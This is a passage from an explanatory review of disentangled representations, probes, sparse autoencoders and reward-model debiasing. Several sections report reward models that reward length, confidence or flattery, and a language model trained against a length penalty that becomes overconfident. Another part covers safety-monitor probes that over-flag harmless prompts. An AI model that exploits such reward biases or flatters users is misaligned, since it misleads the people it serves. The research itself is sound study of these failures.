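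The physics may explain this result. The light that reaches the camera depends on cos²(θ₁ − θ₂), where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two angles. Angles of 10° and 40° therefore let through as much light as angles of 50° and 80°. Only faint reflections around the edge of the image distinguish the two settings. The same image encoder recovered the angles almost perfectly when trained with labels, so it had enough capacity. Gamella and colleagues suggest that such a subtle signal may be hard to find without labels, but they call this a guess made after the fact.

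CITRIS assigns a group of latents to each factor, and each group should predict only its own factor. In an independent test, the groups predicted their own factors poorly, and the R² for predicting a wrong factor reached 0.62. The researchers omitted the original study's model-selection step because it requires the true factors. They could not identify the cause of the failure.

The diagnosis therefore differs between methods. The real images violate an assumption of the contrastive method. The other two methods fail even on simulated images, so the cause may be the training itself or the amount of data. Gamella and colleagues had reproduced the original experiments, consulted the methods' authors where they needed help, and tried many settings, with little effect. They conclude that the theory is already quite advanced and that the field also needs reliable implementations.

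The process that forms the images in this test is real, but the researchers chose how the factors influence one another. The tunnel is also so simple that success there would be little evidence that a method works on hospital images. Failure is more informative, because a general method should be able to recover five factors that a small supervised network can read.

### More realistic simulations

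Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) built a larger benchmark, *CausalVerse*, from detailed simulations of people, physical processes, robots and traffic. They ran four methods on images of a ball on a slope, a cylinder compressing a spring and light passing through a material. The table shows averages over the three scenes.

| Method | MCC | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the true factors | 0.99 | 0.99 |
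| Sufficient change | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Multiview | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism sparsity | 0.26 | 0.32 |

The first three unsupervised methods preserve most of the information about the factors but don't give each factor its own latent. Contrastive learning and the multiview method aim only to recover blocks of factors, so this result doesn't count against them. But the high R² does not show that each block contains only its own factors, because R² doesn't detect extra information about other factors. Joshi and colleagues warn that every common metric of this kind fails in at least one ordinary setting.

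By design, the data did not meet all the methods' assumptions. Sufficient change, for example, needs more than twice as many environments as changing factors, but it had only four. Its MCC was clearly higher on a new version of the spring scene with enough environments. When the researchers gave it wrong environment labels in a test on images of people, its R² fell to −6.8, far worse than always predicting the average. Some of the tested methods come from the same research group as the benchmark, so bias against the methods is unlikely to explain the low scores.

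These results support the theory more than its use in practice. Acartürk and colleagues similarly say that each assumption may be reasonable in some setting, but that real systems may not satisfy all of them at once.

### Does disentanglement help with new images?

Older studies tested whether disentangled encoders generalize better to factor values or combinations that were missing from the training data. This is harder than handling a correlation shift in which every combination has at least a few training examples.

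Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020) reported encouraging results in *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*. They trained 1,080 variational autoencoders on simulated images of a robot finger moving a cube. The seven factors that varied across the images were partly correlated, because the finger can't pass through the cube or the floor. Half of the models learned from pairs of images that differed in a single factor, and only these reached high disentanglement.

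The researchers then trained small models on images with some cube colours to predict the factors from the latents, and tested them on other colours or on real photographs. Encoders with higher disentanglement scores generally gave better predictions in these tests. But among the models trained on pairs, the more disentangled ones also reconstructed images better, so disentanglement may partly have been a sign of a better encoder overall.

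A year later, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) reached a more negative result in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*. They trained more than 2,000 models using 17 approaches, including four disentanglement methods. Some tests used new combinations of values seen in training. For example, a model trained on small hearts and large squares might have to judge the size of small squares. Other tests used values between or beyond those seen in training.

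All the approaches performed poorly, with or without labels, and did worse on more realistic images. When a factor took a value outside the training range, the models tended to predict a value inside that range. For example, an encoder trained only on small and medium objects would tend to underestimate the size of a large one.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Dittadi and colleagues scored only the factors that hadn't changed, so they measured whether a new cube colour disturbed predictions of other factors, such as the cube's position. Schott and colleagues also found that predictions of the other factors stayed fairly accurate, as long as only one factor was outside its training range. An encoder can therefore keep a new colour from interfering with position even if it can't identify the colour. For a classifier that should ignore a non-causal factor, preventing this interference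 matters more than identifying the factor's new value.

Later papers describe the evidence as inconclusive. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) cites a 2022 study in which even well-disentangled encoders did not reliably do better on unfamiliar data. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) describes the evidence as often "mixed or limited", citing work by Dittadi, Montero and others.

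*Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) compared ordinary large image encoders with encoders that separate objects rather than factors, giving each object in a scene its own part of the representation. Both were tested on answering questions about rendered scenes with unfamiliar combinations of properties. The object-based encoders did better on the harder combinations, and were generally preferable when training data was scarce or uniform, or when the model that answered the questions had little computing power. On easier combinations, the ordinary encoders could match and sometimes outperform them, but usually only with large, varied training data and a larger question-answering model.

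## Does the same problem arise inside language models?

A language model turns text into vectors, and people fit simple classifiers to those vectors to detect what a text contains or estimate how good an answer is. These classifiers pick up spurious correlations, as image classifiers do. But the language model is already trained, so people usually have to work with whatever mixture of factors its vectors contain. The model also seems to represent more factors than its vectors have dimensions, in which case no linear map can separate them all.

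### Probes on a frozen encoder

At each layer, a language model represents every word or word fragment as a vector of numbers, called its activations. Researchers train a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on these activations to detect a concept such as sentiment, without changing the model. "Concept" in this literature means a factor of variation. The probe's weights define a direction in activation space, called a concept vector.

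A probe learns from the correlations in its own training data. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) compared ways of extracting a concept from two language models. In one test, the target was a person's occupation and the nuisance, or non-causal factor, was gender. In two others, the target was the sentiment of an Amazon review, and the nuisance was negation in one and first-person wording in the other. Klein measured how much each probe's score depended on the nuisance among texts with the same target value, and how much the score changed when an edit altered only the nuisance. Placebo edits gave a baseline, since any edit may change the score a little.

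In three of the four settings, probes trained on correlated data had equivalent AUROC but differed up to several-fold in their sensitivity to the nuisance. The probes picked up first-person wording at least as much as negation, although only negation is naturally more common in negative reviews. Training on decorrelated data removed the systematic effect. The activations therefore contained enough information for a better probe, as the image encoders did when Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only the last layer.

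Probes used as safety monitors can have the same fault. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes that detect harmful requests kept a similar AUROC on later versions of a model, even though the relevant direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees. But on an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful.

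A probe trained without any examples of a concept can still detect it, as an experiment on an image network showed. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained ordinary probes for 148 concepts, such as "horse", using 50 images that contained the concept and 50 that didn't. They then collected images without a horse that the horse probe had wrongly accepted, and trained a second probe to distinguish these from other images without a horse. These second probes detected their concepts with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes.

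The two directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means identical), higher than the 0.44 between the probes for "sink" and "toilet". Some of this similarity comes from the design, because the second probe's training images were selected using the first probe. Some of the wrongly accepted images may also contain things that look like the concept, and accepting those is a different fault from relying on the background. Still, the accuracy figures show that a good score doesn't establish what a probe detects.

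### More features than dimensions

We have assumed so far that an encoder has at least as many latents as there are factors. Language models probably don't, since text varies in a huge number of ways. The superposition hypothesis is that networks fit in the extra features by giving them overlapping directions. As Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues explain, a space with n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones can grow exponentially with n.

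Take three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0)

d₂ = (−½, √3/2)

d₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

If only the first feature is active, the activations are (1, 0). Their dot products with the three directions are 1, −½ and −½, but the last two should be 0 because the second and third features are absent. No choice of weights gives the right value for every feature in every case, because a linear map from two dimensions can't produce three independent outputs. The theorem that a linear classifier can undo linear mixing doesn't apply here, because it requires the mixing to be invertible.

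A nonlinear step that replaces negative values with zero turns (1, −½, −½) into (1, 0, 0), which is correct. This works because only one feature was active. If all three are active, their directions cancel and the activations are (0, 0), the same as when no feature is active. Features can therefore share dimensions only if few of them are active at the same time.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders use this idea to unmix the activations after the language model has finished training. They need no labels. The encoder turns the activations h into a longer vector f, and the decoder tries to rebuild h from it:

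f = ReLU(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ|

where the second term favours vectors f with few nonzero entries. Each entry of f is a latent with its own direction, a column of W_dec. The hope is that each latent follows one concept.

This hope can fail when concepts are correlated. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an autoencoder with fewer latents than there are features merges correlated features. In one of the paper's examples, one feature is active alone in 30% of inputs and together with a second feature in another 10%. The features have perpendicular directions of length 1, and the autoencoder has a single latent. Suppose its bias terms are zero. If the latent follows the first feature exactly, the average squared error is 0.10, because the reconstruction misses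 the second feature whenever it occurs. Tilting the latent's direction about 17 degrees towards the second feature lowers the error to 0.07. Mixing the features is therefore the best solution to the training problem, as it was for the encoder that received noisy observations.

The autoencoder separated features that were merely correlated when it had one latent per feature. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so Chanin and colleagues tested for mixing indirectly. They added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder, continued training, and measured how far the old latents moved along the directions of the new ones. If the old latents had not mixed features, they should have moved no more than chance would predict. On the language model Gemma-2-2B, this movement fell sharply as the autoencoders grew from 128 latents to 65,536, but never reached zero.

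Making the autoencoder wider reduces mixing but worsens another problem, which Chanin and colleagues call feature absorption. When one feature implies another, a wide autoencoder's latent for the more general feature tends to stay off for some inputs where it should be active. A latent for cities in the USA, for example, may stay off for New York and Detroit because each has its own latent.

### Four concepts with controlled correlations

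Most studies of language models can't check for entanglement because nobody knows the true factors. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences from grammar rules so that they knew the values of four concepts for every sentence: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (science, news, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is an active, present-tense, positive sentence about science.

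They ran 382,459 such sentences through two language models, the small Pythia-70M and the larger Gemma-2-2B, and trained probes and several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations. In the training sentences, they made positive sentiment correlate with the science domain, at strengths from 0 to 1. The 1,007 test sentences had no such correlation. They used the MCC as the main score, treating each probe's output as a latent.

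Probes recovered the concepts best until the training correlation reached 0.9. Their scores were steady up to a correlation of 0.5, then fell. SpADE, an autoencoder whose latents depend on the distance between the activations and a set of learned points, followed the same pattern.

Sparse shift autoencoders kept a steady score even at a correlation of 1, though the probes scored better at lower correlations. These autoencoders learn from the difference between the activations of two sentences, and their theory assumes that only some concepts change within a pair. The comparison is imperfect because they used the last layer of each language model and the others used a middle layer. At a correlation of 1, the sentences contain no evidence about which of the two concepts a latent follows, so any separation has to come from the method's assumptions.

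The DCI scores looked encouraging. Disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness were high for every kind of autoencoder, meaning that most latents were related to one concept and a simple classifier could recover all the concepts. Completeness was low because concepts were spread over several latents. Giving a probe more than about ten latents typically helped little.

### Changing one concept without changing others

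These scores describe what the latents correlate with. Mueller and colleagues also intervened on the latents, which is called steering. For each concept value, such as "positive", they set the most correlated latent to five times its highest value in the training data, decoded the result and passed it to the rest of the language model. They then used probes on the last layer to measure how much the log-odds of every concept had changed.

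Two ratios summarise the effects. Selectivity is a latent's effect on its own concept divided by the sum of its effects on the other concepts. Independence divides the same effect by the sum of the effects of the other concepts' latents on that concept. Both ratios would be very large if the concepts were separate. The table gives their averages.

| Autoencoder | Training correlation | Pythia, selectivity | Pythia, independence | Gemma, selectivity | Gemma, independence |
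|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.72 |

Top-K autoencoders keep a fixed number of the largest latents and set the rest to zero. The other three concepts have eight values between them, so a selectivity of 0.3 for "positive" means that the average side effect is about 40% as large as the intended effect. Some latents did better, and the best selectivity for any concept was 1.29.

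Raising the spurious correlation in the autoencoder's training data from 0.1 to 0.9 made no consistent difference to the side effects, so that correlation can't be their main cause. Interactions between latents can't explain them either, because when Mueller and colleagues steered two latents at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects (R² of at least 0.98).

Overlapping directions could produce both results. In the example with three features in two dimensions, adding d₁ to the activations raises the reading along d₁ by 1 and lowers the other two readings by ½ each. The effects of several such additions add up. Alternatively, the latents that detect a concept in the input may differ from those that control it in the output. Mueller and colleagues therefore repeated the test with latents chosen for their influence on the last layer. The effects were larger but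 slightly less selective.

The sentences are much simpler than ordinary text and there are only four concepts, which should make the concepts easier to separate. The side effects are therefore a serious warning for anyone who plans to change one concept in a language model without changing others.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Sparse autoencoders can be useful without being perfectly disentangled. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used them to repair a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse a woman, so the data could not be rebalanced to remove the spurious correlation.

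They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, then applied a method they call SHIFT:

1. Estimate how much each autoencoder latent, at many points inside the language model, contributes to the classifier's predictions. This left 67 latents.
2. Read the texts that activate each latent most strongly and judge whether it is relevant to a person's profession. They judged 55 to be irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women.
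3. Set those latents to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the original biased data.

The next table gives results on a balanced set of male and female professors and nurses. The second column is the share of predictions that match the person's gender, where 50% means the predictions are unrelated to gender.

| Classifier | Correct profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
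| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 latents removed by human judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 latents most tied to gender removed | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons most tied to gender removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The repaired classifier nearly matches one trained on balanced data. Retraining it on biographies in which gender predicts the profession perfectly didn't restore its reliance on gender, presumably because the edited language model no longer passed on much information about gender. The researchers used gender labels to choose the latents and neurons in the fourth and fifth rows, but choosing by human judgement worked at least as well. Single neurons were a poor substitute for latents because almost none had a recognisable meaning.

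This is a favourable case because the language model is tiny, 67 latents are few enough to read, and the people judging them knew that gender was the shortcut. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the test with autoencoders specialised for a narrower domain and improved profession accuracy by another 1.7%.

People can also misinterpret what latents represent. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla (2026) trained an autoencoder on data selected by a reward for good reasoning. Some of its 16,384 latents clearly separated good solutions from bad ones, but these latents had mostly picked up whether a solution was complete. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the good solutions and 69% of the bad ones. Length, a closed reasoning block and a boxed answer together separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.70.

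### Testing a shortcut by editing the text

Another approach changes the input text rather than the activations. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model to propose surface patterns that may act as shortcuts, each written as a short program that checks whether a text contains the pattern. Statistical tests then select the patterns that are associated with a label. Another language model rewrites texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and the researchers measure how much the classifier's prediction changes.

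They tried this on MultiNLI, the task about contradictory sentences. Of the ten patterns that passed the statistical tests, the edits confirmed that the classifier BERT used nine and that RoBERTa, a similar classifier, used six. In the data, the odds of a contradiction were ten times as high when one of the patterns was present, but neither classifier relied on that pattern. The method correctly found no shortcuts in a sentiment task, because words like "wonderful" are part of what the label measures.

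The confirmed patterns can replace human labels in defining the groups that rebalancing needs. On CivilComments, retraining only BERT's last layer on groups defined by the patterns raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, slightly above the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues had reached with human labels. On MultiNLI, retraining the last layer didn't help BERT, but training the whole network alongside a simple model given only the shortcuts raised accuracy on a test of misleading word overlap by 12.6 percentage points. The patterns in MultiNLI may therefore be mixed into the encoder in a way that retraining the last layer can't undo.

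The method can find only shortcuts that a short program can describe, so it misses shortcuts such as writing style. An edit may also change more than its target. In a check of 100 edited texts, 94 kept the correct label.

### Reward models that confuse quality with style

A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers train the language model to produce answers with high scores. It usually consists of a language model as the encoder and one linear layer:

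r = w · h + b

Training a reward model uses pairs of answers and minimises −log σ(r₊ − r₋), where r₊ is the score of the answer people preferred, r₋ is the score of the other and σ is the logistic function. If the preferred answers tend to be longer or more confident, the model can learn to reward length or confidence.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tried to remove such attributes from five reward models. For length, they took correct answers to maths problems and wordier versions of the same answers, and subtracted the average activations of one set from those of the other. With p for this direction, scaled to length 1, they replaced h with h − (p · h)p. Since the last layer is linear,

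w · (h − (p · h)p) = (w − (w · p)p) · h

so the edit is the same as removing that direction from the weights. In the oldest model, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07 on a broad set of other prompts. Average accuracy across the five models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. Several newer models had the opposite fault and penalised long answers, probably because their developers had overcorrected.

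Removing directions can also destroy useful information. Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models prefer answers that state high confidence when right and low confidence when wrong. After they removed the directions for stated confidence, the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 in another, where the original preference had been informative.

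Flattery was harder to remove. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models scored it above the correct one 24% to 63% of the time, even on questions they otherwise got right. Removing the direction for agreement also reduced agreement with correct suggestions. This direction resembles the latent e + ½s in the X-ray example, which mixes fluid with sex.

*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) learns the directions with a sparse autoencoder that has a labelled latent for each attribute, such as length, confidence or flattery. The method uses natural differences between answers to train each latent to track its attribute, and controlled rewrites, such as a lengthened answer, to set the latent's direction. For a new set of answers, it estimates which attributes affect the scores most and edits the last layer to reduce their influence. Across five reward models, accuracy rose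 by an average of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points on three benchmarks. These benchmarks focus on cases where style and quality conflict, so the gains are larger than they would be on ordinary answers.

CausalRM, introduced in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), is the closest of these methods to causal disentanglement. It splits the encoder's output into a causal block and a non-causal block, and the last layer receives only the causal one. An adversary is trained to predict people's preferences from the non-causal block, while the encoder is trained to prevent this. A decoder is trained to reconstruct the original activations from both blocks together, and a penalty limits how much information the causal block holds.

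To test it, they planted a shortcut by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test data, 30% of each kind had the phrase. The table compares accuracy with that of the same method trained and tested without the phrase.

| Reward model | Without the phrase | With the phrase | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
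| Standard | 70.6% | 59.2% | −11.4 |
| Limited information, no split (InfoRM) | 70.8% | 66.8% | −4.0 |
| CausalRM | 72.3% | 70.6% | −1.7 |

Most of the protection appears even without the split, so limiting the information probably matters more than having two blocks. The adversary also works in the less useful direction, keeping information about preferences out of the non-causal block. Nothing in the training marks the planted phrase as non-causal, and since the phrase predicts preferences in the training data, the causal block could have kept it.

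Removing one attribute may also shift the problem to another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with a penalty on long answers. The answers became shorter, but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. The researchers prove that a test on a fixed set of answers can't distinguish this outcome from a real improvement, because training changes which answers the language model produces. A proper test must examine the new answers and track several attributes at once. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods and found that none had enough reported evidence to rule out such a shift. In a later test of this kind, Liu and colleagues trained language models with one of their edited reward models. The answers contained less padding and flattery, and another AI model rated their quality as similar.
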